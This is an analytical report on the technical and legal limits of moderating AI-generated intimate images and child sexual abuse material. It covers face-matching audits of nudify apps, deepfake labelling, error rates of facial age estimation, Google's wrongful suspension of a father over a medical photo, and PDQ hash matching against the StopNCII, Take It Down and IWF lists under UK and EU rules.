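| Nudify a colleague's photo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nudify the user's own photo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the colour of a colleague's dress | Yes | No | No |
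| Make a nude image of a named celebrity, with no photo supplied | No photo to compare | Yes | No |

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the fourth case is a gap and suggest adding celebrity recognition, but note that 96% of the NCII requests to their own app concerned people who were not public figures. They also call the similarity threshold arbitrary. The check misses edits that slightly altered the face if the threshold is too high, and treats two different women as the same person if it is too low. Cui and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3 in their research to match faces in requests and results on 4chan, but a tool that blocks its users may need a different value.

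Defining sexual content is also difficult. Some users asked for sexual poses in which the woman stayed dressed, and a nudity detector would miss the resulting images. Bouchaud and Faddoul present the check as a reasonable first filter rather than a complete solution, and give no error rates for it.

The second row of the table shows that the check does not establish consent. Someone who nudifies her own photo produces the same two scores as a stranger who nudifies it. An adult creator who only wants better lighting in a nude photo of herself would also trigger the check, because it scores only the finished picture, not the change. Scoring the sexual content before the edit as well would keep the lighting edit from triggering the check, but it still would not establish consent.

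Consent matters much less when the same check is used to audit an app. A tester can submit an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and see whether the app returns a nude version with the same face. No real person is harmed, and the result shows whether the app would make a nude image of a stranger for any user. AI Forensics built a system that runs this test automatically on Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that it had found multiple such apps.

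Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that Hugging Face can moderate these apps even though they run arbitrary code, which some people had said made moderation impossible. They report that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing apps use the same open-source framework, which lets other software send requests to almost any app built with it. The check is more convincing as a way to audit apps than as a filter on every request. An editing tool that used it as a filter would block some people's edits of themselves, though many operators might reasonably accept that.

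### Does a label help the person in the picture?

A platform that detects an AI image can label, hide or remove it. In a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues argue that research on deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of people) has concentrated on protecting viewers from deception and neglected the people depicted.

One literature review covered papers from 2020 to 2025 on detecting or watermarking synthetic images. It started with the 100 most cited papers that came from top conferences or had more than 80 citations. Excluding irrelevant ones, such as work on detecting tumours, left 39. Of these, 34 did not mention non-consensual intimate imagery, 5 mentioned it only in passing, and none presented a defence designed for it.

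This is good evidence that influential work on detection and watermarking has ignored NCII. It is weaker evidence for Qiwei and colleagues' broader claim that the field has settled on tools for checking authenticity, because the search terms included words like "detection", "forensics" and "watermark" and could easily have missed papers about preventing nudification. They also write that AI-generated NCII accounts for most use of generative AI, but their sources cover Grok's images and deepfake videos, which are a small part of what people do with AI.

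The paper's main argument, which the Oversight Board also made about Meta's labels, does not depend on that figure. A woman whose classmates are passing around a nudified picture of her is humiliated even if the picture is labeled as fake. The paper cites research showing that prominent forums for this material already routinely label it as fake.

Qiwei and colleagues go further and describe three ways in which authenticity tools could do harm:

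- A platform might label an image instead of removing it, and so protect an abuser who openly admits to using AI.
- Abusers might use a detector to pick out the authentic images, which they could then use to harass the women in them.
- A detector might confirm that a leaked photo is real when the woman in it had been able to cast doubt on it.

The first danger is the most immediate because platform policies and the EU's AI Act already emphasize labelling. The Act now also bans systems that make such images, however. The other two dangers are plausible, but the paper offers no measured cases of either. To support the second, it cites a study in which people found sexual images less arousing when they believed AI had made them. That finding could equally support labels, since a label might make fakes less attractive to share.

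Labels may also help a woman whose employer or family believes that a fake picture is real. Qiwei and colleagues accept that deceiving viewers can harm the person depicted, for example by damaging a politician's reputation. For a teacher facing dismissal over a nudified photo, proof that it is fake could save her job. A private report could provide that proof without leaving the picture online under a public label.

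Detection errors make public labels riskier. The best system in Yu and colleagues' test missed 40% of AI images. If a platform labels the fakes it catches, users may assume that unlabelled pictures are real, which would leave some victims of nudification worse off than with no labels. Qiwei and colleagues recommend using detection as an internal flag to restrict or review sexualized images of real people. This seems right, because the platform can then act on an uncertain result without announcing it.

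They answer three objections to asking machine-learning researchers to work on NCII. One objection is that abuse is a matter for law and policy. They agree that laws are essential but point out that AI tools change faster than legislation, and that engineers, lawyers and advocates already work together against CSAM.

Another objection is that technical prevention doesn't work. One proposed defence adds invisible noise to a photo before its owner posts it, to try to spoil later edits. Qiwei and colleagues concede that such defences are fragile, but say they could still deter teenagers and ex-partners with little technical skill. The later BODYBENCH study, which involved several of the same researchers, weakens this reply. It tested four of these defences against nudification, and only one gave strong protection, under conditions that no real user could guarantee.

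The last objection is that researchers have little incentive to study the subject, because reviewers are uncomfortable with it and institutions offer little support. Qiwei and colleagues reply that the field developed the techniques abusers now use, and that research on algorithmic fairness was also marginal until a few people made it respectable. They want researchers to study the subject only with safeguards and in partnership with experts on sexual violence.

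### When it matters whether AI was used

Investigators trying to find a victim need to know whether an image is synthetic, and the need is especially urgent for images of children. An authentic image of abuse shows a real person who may still be in danger, and details of the room may help police find her. If the image is entirely invented, searching for the person in it wastes time that real victims need. In an edited image, the scene may be false while the face belongs to a real person who needs help.

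Whether an image is synthetic also affects which offence a prosecutor has to prove. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets different requirements for authentic images and AI forgeries. A defendant might try to cast doubt on an authentic video by claiming it is AI-generated, a tactic that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". A false positive from a detector could then help someone who had published a real recording of abuse.

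Ali suggests requiring several methods to agree, much as Scottish criminal law requires a second independent source for crucial facts. The test combined four detectors with the SynthID check on 200 AI images and 200 photographs:

| Methods that must agree | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three | 69% | 0% |

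Requiring two methods instead of one removed most of the false alarms and lowered recall modestly. Ali did not compare this with using a stricter threshold on one good detector, which might achieve something similar. Even zero false alarms among 200 photographs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.8%, which is too high for a court to rely on these methods without other evidence. The original photo on a seized phone, or an editing app's record of the request, could settle the question far more firmly.

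Regulators may also want to know which tool made an image, particularly now that the EU bans systems that generate NCII. Hive's detector predicts which generator was used. In Ali's test, it was right for 117 (70%) of the 168 GPT-Image-2 images that it detected as synthetic. An investigator could use such a prediction to decide which company to contact first, but at that accuracy it would be a poor basis for a fine.

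## Whether the person is a minor

Unlike consent, a person's age when a photograph was taken is a fixed fact that a birth certificate and the date of the photograph can establish. If a platform knows that the person in a sexual image was 15, it doesn't need to know whether she consented, because under most laws her consent is no defence. But platforms rarely have the birth certificate, and the image shows only how old she looks.

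Even when the person is a minor, prosecutors using the TAKE IT DOWN Act must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Neither intent nor consent is visible in the image itself. A picture of a toddler in the bath may be a family memory or exploitation, depending on who is sharing it and why.

### Actual, apparent and claimed age

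A platform may have up to three ages for the person in a picture: her actual age at the time of the picture, the age she appears to be, and the age an account claims. Suppose a 24-year-old woman posts an explicit picture she took of herself at 17. Her account correctly lists her as 24, and a model estimates that the person pictured is 20. In most countries the picture is still CSAM. An identity check would mislead the platform further by confirming that she is an adult today. The account may also belong to someone other than the person pictured, and a 15-year-old can enter a false year of birth.

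An invented child in an AI image has no actual age, so the only evidence is how old the child looks and, if the platform has it, the prompt. Some laws therefore consider apparent age. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers sexual images of a person who appears to be a child, but lets member states exempt images of someone who was in fact 18 or over. In a country with that exemption, a young-looking performer's passport could show that an image is exempt.

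### How accurately software estimates age

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public test of it. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran companies' algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa offices, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. The August 2025 edition of the results covers 33 algorithms.

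The usual measure of age-estimation accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and actual age. On one set of visa photos, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. For people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from Regula was off by an average of 2.0 years on arrest photos and 2.6 on border photos. One from Jumio was off by 2.9 years on arrest photos and 5.6 on border photos. Border officers take their photos with a webcam, so heads are often at an angle and the contrast is lower. Intimate images vary far more, and many don't show the face, so these algorithms would probably do worse on them.

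An average error of two or three years sounds small, but it matters a great deal close to 18. Suppose a program's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the true age with a standard deviation of three years. Its mean absolute error would be about 2.4 years, close to NIST's better results. For people of actual age *a*, the share whom the program places below a cut-off age *c* is:

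share below *c* = Φ((*c* − *a*) / 3)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations from its centre. For a 20-year-old and a cut-off of 18, *z* is −2/3 and the share is about 25%.

| Actual age | Estimated under 18 | Estimated under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 17 | 63% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% |
| 22 | 9% | 84% |
| 25 | 1% | 50% |
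| 30 | under 0.1% | 5% |

With a cut-off of 18, the program classifies a quarter of 20-year-olds as minors and a quarter of 16-year-olds as adults. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites a NIST mean error of 3.08 years, which would raise both figures to about 30%. Even at the lower rate, on an adult site with pictures of 1,000 people aged 20 and ten aged 16, the program would flag about 250 of the adults and seven or eight of the minors, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

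Shops that sell alcohol deal with uncertainty about age by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification, a policy known as Challenge 25. This works because the customer is present and can show it. A moderator looking at a picture of an unknown woman cannot ask her for identification, and a cut-off of 25 would treat 95% of 20-year-olds as possible minors.

NIST also measures how often an algorithm puts a minor at 25 or over. It calls this a false positive, but for a moderator it means a missed child. These are some of the results on photos from immigration offices:

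| Algorithm | Boys aged 14–17 judged 25 or over | Girls aged 14–17 judged 25 or over | All 17-year-olds judged 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (newer version) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Regula | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Yoti (newest version) | 0.8% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Neurotechnology (older version) | 24.8% | 17.8% | 35.3% |

Of the 33 algorithms, 30 made this mistake more often with girls than with boys. Differences in age between the two groups could explain part of this gap, since 17-year-olds pass for 25 far more often than 14-year-olds do. The last column averages over both sexes and six regions of birth. The lowest figure for 17-year-olds, Idemia's 1.9%, is still well above the 0.4% that the bell curve predicts, so real errors include more large overestimates than in the illustration.

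NIST uses region of birth as a rough indicator of ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on region of birth, and that no algorithm was best for every group. The gaps have narrowed since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 results, Innovatrics brought its mean error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. Dermalog had the lowest rate of minors judged 25 or over, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. But Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings still shifted with demographics, image resolution and the chosen cut-off. A platform that picked the top-ranked algorithm overall might well have chosen a poor one for its own users.

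These averages also don't show how often errors fall on the same person. A woman of 23 who looks 15 will probably look 15 in most of her pictures, so an algorithm that misjudges one of them is likely to misjudge the rest. She could lose her whole account while most women her age never have a problem. An identity document and a reliable date for each picture would show that she was an adult, which a better estimate of how old she looks could not do.

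### Combining age with sexual content

A CSAM classifier has to recognize both a child and sexual content in the same image. A developer can run two models, one for apparent age and one for sexual content, and flag an image if both scores exceed their thresholds. AI Forensics counted Grok's images of young people in roughly this way. A developer with access to confirmed abuse images can instead train a single model on them, so that it learns from the whole scene. Platforms can find known CSAM by matching images against existing lists, without using either method.

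A system that flags an image only when two models agree will miss any image that either model misses. If one model catches 95% of explicit images and the other recognizes 75% of 16-year-olds as minors, together they catch about 71% of explicit images of 16-year-olds, assuming their errors are independent. The system can also flag an innocent picture when both models are correct, such as a photo of a naked toddler on a beach, which contains both a child and nudity.

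Developers cannot collect training data as they would for other classifiers, because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions for bodies such as the police and some hotlines. Even accidental possession can have consequences. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. His report to a child safety organization led to the dataset's removal, but Google locked him out of his accounts for months.

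Developers can lawfully avoid training on CSAM by training two models separately, one to estimate age from ordinary pictures of children of known age and one to detect pornography from adult material. The combined system is then trained without any examples of what it is supposed to find. A developer could also send its code to an organization legally allowed to hold CSAM, which would train or test the model and return only the results. Either way, someone with legal access to the images has to run the final test, and outside researchers cannot assemble a second collection to check it. Age estimation is much easier to test openly, because NIST can use photographs of clothed people.

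An accuracy figure for a CSAM classifier therefore means little without the name of the tester and a description of the test images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, sees very different groups of children depending on the kind of case. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 97% of the AI images it identified in 2025 depicted girls, most commonly aged 7 to 10. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* reports that 95% of the sextortion cases reported to its helpline involved boys. A classifier could do very well on the AI images and badly on pictures of 16-year-old boys, whose age is harder to judge.

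### A photograph for the doctor

In the best-known mistake in this field, the software probably recognized the picture correctly. In February 2021, a nurse advised a San Francisco couple to send photographs of their toddler's swollen genital area before a video appointment. According to TechSpot, the mother took them with her husband's Android phone and texted them to her own so that she could upload them to the health provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics.

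An algorithm at Google flagged the photographs, and human moderators decided they broke the company's rules. Google disabled the account of the father, whom the New York Times identified only as Mark, for "harmful content" that might be illegal. According to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*, he lost access to more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone plan, which was with Google.

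Google also reported Mark to the authorities without telling him. San Francisco police served search warrants on Google and his internet provider, asking for everything in his account, including his messages, searches and location history. The search took place within a week of the photographs being taken. Mark learned of it in December from a police letter, according to New York Times passages reprinted on Slashdot. He rang the investigator, who said the case was closed. The investigator had tried to reach him earlier, but Mark's phone number and email address had not worked.

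The police had concluded that no crime occurred, but Google refused to reinstate Mark even after he gave it their documents. The digital rights group EFF adds that Google employees had looked through his entire collection of family photos, and that a father in Houston had a similar experience. EFF writes that police "quickly cleared" both men, whereas The Independent describes an investigation of nearly ten months. Both accounts may be right, because the letter's date does not show when the police reached their conclusion.

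The photographs were new, so they cannot have matched a list of known CSAM. They showed a child's genitals, but the reason for taking them was innocent. That reason was not visible in the photographs, and human review did not correct the flag. Gizmodo quotes the law professor Kate Klonick on the difficulty of accounting for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the photographer's intentions.

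The family's messages to the health provider did contain evidence of those intentions. But a company that read such messages after every flag would be searching private medical correspondence based only on a classifier's output. Google's staff examined much of Mark's life and still reached the wrong conclusion. Letting a parent explain and attach the nurse's request would have given the reviewer more useful evidence with much less intrusion.

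### What Google has changed

Google said in 2022 that its reviewers consult paediatricians to recognize when someone may be seeking medical advice. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google then promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process in which users could submit more context. Under its published rules, Google reviews such an appeal up to twice and closes any further appeals. Users can add information the second time, and they must agree to let Google examine their account data.

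The reviewers had lacked context, so the changes address the right weakness, but they came too late for Mark. In Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, the reporter Kashmir Hill confirmed that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some data that Google had given to the police. Google did restore a Colorado mother's account after four months, once the Times had raised the case. Her nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked.

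*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) reports that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts under its child abuse rules in 2021, and even more in the first half of 2022. Nobody can infer an error rate from the people whose cases reached a newspaper, but if 1% of the 2021 decisions were mistakes, more than 2,700 people wrongly lost their accounts.

When Facebook's data scientists examined why people share such images, they found that more than 75% of a small sample of flagged users "did not exhibit malicious intent", the NZ Herald reports. Some were passing on a crude meme, and others were teenagers in a relationship who had shared intimate images of themselves. Those flags may still have been correct, since sharing such a meme may be illegal and may hurt the child in it. But the finding suggests that a platform that treats every flagged user as a predator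 will usually misjudge their intent, even when it classifies the image correctly.

### Images that teenagers make of themselves

In Europe, the age of sexual consent is generally between 14 and 16, while CSAM laws usually protect everyone under 18. Two 16-year-olds may therefore be free to have sex but risk committing an offence if they photograph it. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how EU law handles these "sexually autonomous minors".

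Two EU directives apply. The 2011 directive deals with CSAM and does not depend on consent, because it is meant to protect children's development. A 2024 directive on violence against women makes it a crime to share intimate or manipulated material without consent. It explicitly covers girls and leaves the 2011 directive in force. Member states have until 2027 to put the 2024 directive into national law.

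Suppose a 16-year-old girl sends her boyfriend an intimate picture and he forwards it to his class. Under the 2024 directive, his offence is sharing it without her consent. Under CSAM law, the picture may have been illegal before he forwarded it, in which case she could be both a victim and an offender. Rigotti and colleagues point out that the choice of offence has different legal and social consequences for the girl and the boy. They argue that courts and authorities should respect the sexual autonomy of teenagers who have reached the age of consent.

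This is a sensible principle for a court, which can hear from both teenagers. It is much harder for a platform to apply, because the platform may be unable to tell 16 from 20 and cannot know whether the girl sent the picture freely. Sextortion is a strong reason not to presume that she did. The platform should take down the forwarded picture under either directive. The difficult decision is whether to treat everyone who handled it, including the girl who took it, as a suspected abuser.

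Under-18s in Britain can also use Report Remove, a confidential service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, to report sexual images of themselves that have spread or might spread. If an image meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse, the IWF works to remove it and can block it from being uploaded elsewhere. The child supplies their identity and age, the two facts that a classifier has most trouble determining.

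### AI-made images of children

Children can also tell Report Remove that a picture is fake. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports that included suspected fakes, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Of these, 268 met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, compared with 221 the year before. The option to mark a picture as fake was introduced in 2025, which may explain part of the rise. The IWF's analysts confirmed that the images were illegal, but the children labelled them as fake. Their labels are good evidence because children generally know whether they posed for a picture.

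The IWF also counts the AI images it finds across the internet. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the charity assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in that period, about 40% more than in all of 2025. In 2025, AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a larger total of 8,029 for that year because it includes videos. These figures are minimums because they count only what analysts found and assessed, and they partly reflect where the analysts looked.

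Analysts used to recognize many AI images by their overly polished look. The IWF says this stopped working in 2025, when it began to see grainy, badly lit pictures that resembled ordinary photographs. It also suggests that image generators may be poor at imitating early puberty, which could explain why so many of the images show younger children. If so, the ages in these collections partly reflect the software's limits and could change as it improves.

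Countries differ on whether sexual images of children are illegal when they show no real child. In the UK, all such images are illegal. If an AI image is indistinguishable from a photograph, the law treats it as one, while cartoons and other obviously artificial images fall into a separate category of prohibited material. The UK has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce CSAM.

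Some EU member states do not outlaw AI-generated CSAM. A proposed replacement for the 2011 directive would make producing and distributing it a crime throughout the EU. Legislators were still negotiating the text in March 2026, when IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called on them to criminalize the material in all its forms. In October, the IWF again urged the EU to act. The AI Act's ban, in force since December, applies to the systems that make such images and does not fill this gap in criminal law.

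In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly because the images recorded no crime and their production created no victims. Congress responded in 2003 by banning sexually explicit computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor. The law also banned obscene depictions of minors, whether or not the minor exists.

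The Court's reasoning fits AI images less well than the computer graphics of 2002. The IWF reports that offenders often train models on pictures of real children, including known abuse victims, and that some models clearly imitate particular victims. It also argues that viewing such material can make someone more likely to abuse a child. The first point is the stronger objection, because it means that an image that looks invented can harm a real child. A moderator cannot identify that child from the finished picture, just as Google's reviewers could not learn of the nurse's advice from Mark's pictures.

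## Hash matching: recognising images already judged

Hash matching lets platforms reuse an earlier decision about a picture, such as an analyst's finding that it shows the abuse of a child or a woman's report that she never agreed to its publication, so that nobody has to judge every copy again. The software only checks whether an upload is nearly the same as a picture on a list, without judging age, consent or even nudity. The platform then treats the copy as it would treat the original.

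A platform can therefore act on facts that an image cannot show, such as a woman's refusal to consent, as long as someone has added the picture to the list. But one wrong entry can block every copy of a lawful picture on every platform that uses the list.

### How PDQ compares two pictures

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many organizations use to find CSAM, is available only under licence. PDQ does a similar job, and anyone can inspect it, because Meta published the code in 2019, when the whole company was still called Facebook. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that organizations can use such codes to tell whether two files are the same or similar without having the original images. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on Australian police data and outlined how it works:

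1. Shrink the picture by averaging small areas, which discards fine detail.
2. Describe what remains as a mixture of 256 patterns of light and dark, some broad and some finer, and record the strength of each pattern.
3. Find the median of the 256 strengths. Write 1 for every strength above the median and 0 for every other one.
4. Compare the resulting 256-bit code with each code on the list, counting the positions where the bits differ.
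5. Report a match if the count is no higher than a set limit.

The count in step 4 is the Hamming distance. If *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the *i*th bit of picture *x*'s code, the distance between two pictures is:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*h*ᵢ(*x*) − *h*ᵢ(*y*)|, summed over all 256 bits

The four-bit codes 1011 and 1001, for example, have a distance of 1. Dalins and colleagues give PDQ's recommended limit as 30, while the documentation of a PDQ program on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, gives it as 31. The difference hardly matters, because the median rule normally gives every code as many ones as zeros, and the distance between two such codes is always even.

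Suppose a woman has put the code of a private photo on a list, and her ex-partner uploads a smaller copy. Resizing slightly changes the strengths of the patterns, and a few that were close to the median cross it. The new code differs from the listed one in 20 of 256 positions, which is below the limit, so the software reports a match. If he uploads a picture of his dog instead, the codes might differ in 126 positions, and the software reports no match.

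Comparing two unrelated 256-bit codes is like tossing a coin for each bit, so they differ in about 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 20 is more than 13 standard deviations below that average. For two truly random codes, the chance of a distance of 31 or less is below one in 10³⁷.

PDQ's codes for real photographs differ from one another much as random codes would. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made about 50 million comparisons between photos in a collection of a million from Flickr. The average distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. The closest pair differed by only 10 bits, presumably because they were two shots of almost the same scene. Nearly identical shots are common in intimate photography too. If a woman agreed to publish one frame but not the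 next, PDQ might treat them as the same picture.

### How often matching goes wrong

PDQ reliably recognizes the copies that people make in ordinary use. McKeown and Buchanan also compared 250,000 photos with altered versions of themselves:

| Pictures compared | Average differing bits |
|---|---|
| A photo and a heavily compressed copy | 2 |
| A photo and a small thumbnail | 18 |
| Two unrelated photos | 128 |

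Dalins and colleagues ran a similar test on 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations, all of which police had classified as child exploitation material. When they changed the file format, 99.96% of the copies stayed within the limit of 30.

Both studies found that heavier alterations caused many misses. One change that Dalins and colleagues tried made PDQ miss just over half of the copies. McKeown and Buchanan found that some simple edits, which leave a picture easily recognizable to a person, made the hashes of most copies about as different from those of their originals as the hashes of unrelated pictures are. Dalins and colleagues consider PDQ robust unless someone has altered a picture to avoid detection.

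A platform could catch more altered copies by raising the limit on differing bits, but it would also match more innocent pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested a very loose setting, equivalent to 83 differing bits, and found that 1% of harmless images matched something on the list. Random codes come that close only about once in 100 million pairs, but the software compares each upload with every entry, so with a million entries the chance of a false match is about 1%. At that rate, a site that received ten million photos a day would wrongly match about 100,000 of them.

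At the recommended limit, chance matches are so unlikely that a platform can ignore them. Pictures with very little detail are a more realistic problem, because their codes contain little information. PDQ therefore calculates a quality score with each code, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev recommends discarding codes that score 49 or less. The remaining errors should mostly be matches between different pictures that look alike, or correct matches to entries that should never have been on the list.

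### How a picture gets onto a list

According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, assessors view each image or video before the IWF lists it, grade its severity and add details about it, and a separate team checks their work. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* reports 14 assessors and five quality checkers, and the checkers deliberately answer to a different director from the rest of the hotline. The most demanding standard among hotlines requires three trained people to confirm each image independently.

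Adults who want to stop the spread of their own intimate images can use StopNCII, which the British nonprofit SWGfL runs. People who were under 18 when the picture was taken, including those who are now adults, can use Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The service is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

With both services, the person selects a picture, her own phone or computer produces the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. No stranger has to look at the picture, which is a great advantage for someone already distressed about who may have seen it, but it also means nobody has confirmed what the picture shows.

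| List | Who decides to add a picture | Who checks it first | What an entry establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | Trained assessors | Quality checkers | Experts judged it to be child sexual abuse |
| Take It Down | The person reporting it | Nobody | Someone reported being under 18 in it |
| StopNCII | The person reporting it | Nobody | Someone reported it as their own intimate image |

An IWF entry is strong evidence that a picture is illegal, although assessors who don't know the child's identity still have to judge age from appearance. A girl who uses Take It Down knows her own age, so an honest entry may be more accurate than an assessor's estimate. An honest StopNCII entry is better evidence about consent than any feature of the picture, because it comes from the person whose consent matters. But neither Take It Down nor StopNCII can tell from a hash whether an entry is honest.

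Platforms therefore don't normally treat a StopNCII entry as proof. *How StopNCII.org Works* says that participating platforms remove a matching picture if it violates their own policy on intimate image abuse, and SWGfL says that platforms send matches for moderation. The limits of each platform's rules therefore still apply. For example, Meta's non-commercial condition would exclude a picture that a creator sells, even if she had added its hash to StopNCII herself.

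Some platforms also build their own lists, such as Meta's bank of known images, which the Oversight Board criticized for relying on media reports.

### Checking the lists

In July 2023, NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large firms, to verify that 325,885 videos and 213,037 images on NCMEC's CSAM list met the federal legal definition of child pornography. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* describes this as the first audit of any CSAM hash list. Concentrix did the work at no cost to NCMEC.

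The IWF's annual report for 2022 also describes a visit by four independent inspectors, led by Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge. The IWF asked them to check that decisions on hashed images were consistent, sample older cases, and look at how staff handled complaints about their assessments.

An audit like Concentrix's tests whether the pictures on a list belong there. It doesn't measure how often platforms match the wrong picture or how much known abuse is missing from the list. Still, a platform that removes pictures without looking at them needs some assurance that the listed pictures belong there, since its own staff may never see the originals.

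Nobody could audit StopNCII in the same way, because it holds only the hashes. An auditor would have to ask thousands of people for the intimate pictures that the service had promised never to collect. A wrong entry is discovered only if an image matches it and someone reviews the match.

### What the UK now expects

Britain has made this kind of matching part of its online safety rules. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services detect intimate image abuse by matching hashes against a list at least as good as StopNCII's. The measures took effect on 30 September. A platform may choose another method, but it must then prove that the method is equally effective (Ofcom, 2026).

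The hash-matching measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which the government laid before Parliament in June, covers image-sharing services with a high risk of intimate image abuse if they are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also covers large services at medium risk. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* says a parallel measure for search engines aims to stop known abusive images from repeatedly appearing in results.

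Platforms should check the pictures they already host as well as new uploads. They should also balance precision against recall, document how they did so, and review the balance at least every six months.

Ofcom calls a hash "verified" if, by the time it was added to the list, someone had determined that the image was intimate image abuse. StopNCII's hashes are generally unverified. A platform should review the first upload that matches an unverified hash, and may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review where hashes are unverified or the matching is set to favour recall, and less where the system is reliable and a delay would prolong serious harm.

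Open Rights Group's *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025) objected that an unverified database carries a high risk of abuse. Reviewing first matches reduces part of this risk. If someone maliciously lists a politician's press photo, the reviewer will notice at the first match that it isn't an intimate image.

The review is much weaker against a false claim about a real intimate image. Suppose a man lists pictures that his former partner posts willingly, in order to get them taken down. The reviewer sees an intimate image reported as non-consensual, just as with a truthful entry. Ofcom's guidance describes the reviewer's task at this point as determining whether the content is an intimate image, and it allows platforms to use automated technology for that. A nudity classifier could therefore confirm the false entry without any check on whether the woman consented. Open Rights Group gives no examples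 of such abuse, so it may be rare, but the review would do little to reveal it.

If a platform discovers that an entry is wrong, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the lists it uses. A match with a harmless upload doesn't always show that the entry is wrong, because if the match is only approximate, the listed picture may be a different one that is abusive. Ofcom therefore lets a platform rely on the uploaded picture only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly, unless it has other good reasons to think the entry is wrong. StopNCII tells users that its support team cannot remove hashes on request, so someone who lists the wrong picture by mistake may also depend on a platform to notice.

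Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), last updated on 26 October, reports contact with 25 high-risk services. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, while others had blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult sites. Blocking UK visitors may satisfy the regulator, but people in other countries can still see the depicted person's pictures.

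Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated on 16 November 2026, also recommends hash matching for CSAM on more services, including pornographic ones, and recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. These measures still have to go through Parliament.

### How many people and platforms take part

By November 2025, StopNCII had supported more than 785,000 cases and was protecting two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023, and Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* reports more than 166,000 hashes for 2024.

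These numbers show that many people want such a service, but they don't measure how much abuse it has prevented, because people can add a picture to the list that nobody has posted or ever will. A count of matches and the removals that followed would be much more informative.

A hash protects someone only on platforms that check for it. SWGfL names Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, Bumble, OnlyFans and Aylo as StopNCII partners, and Bluesky joined in 2025. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that Google was joining. These partners cover a large share of the pictures people see every day, but not the small offshore sites where most of the harm takes place.

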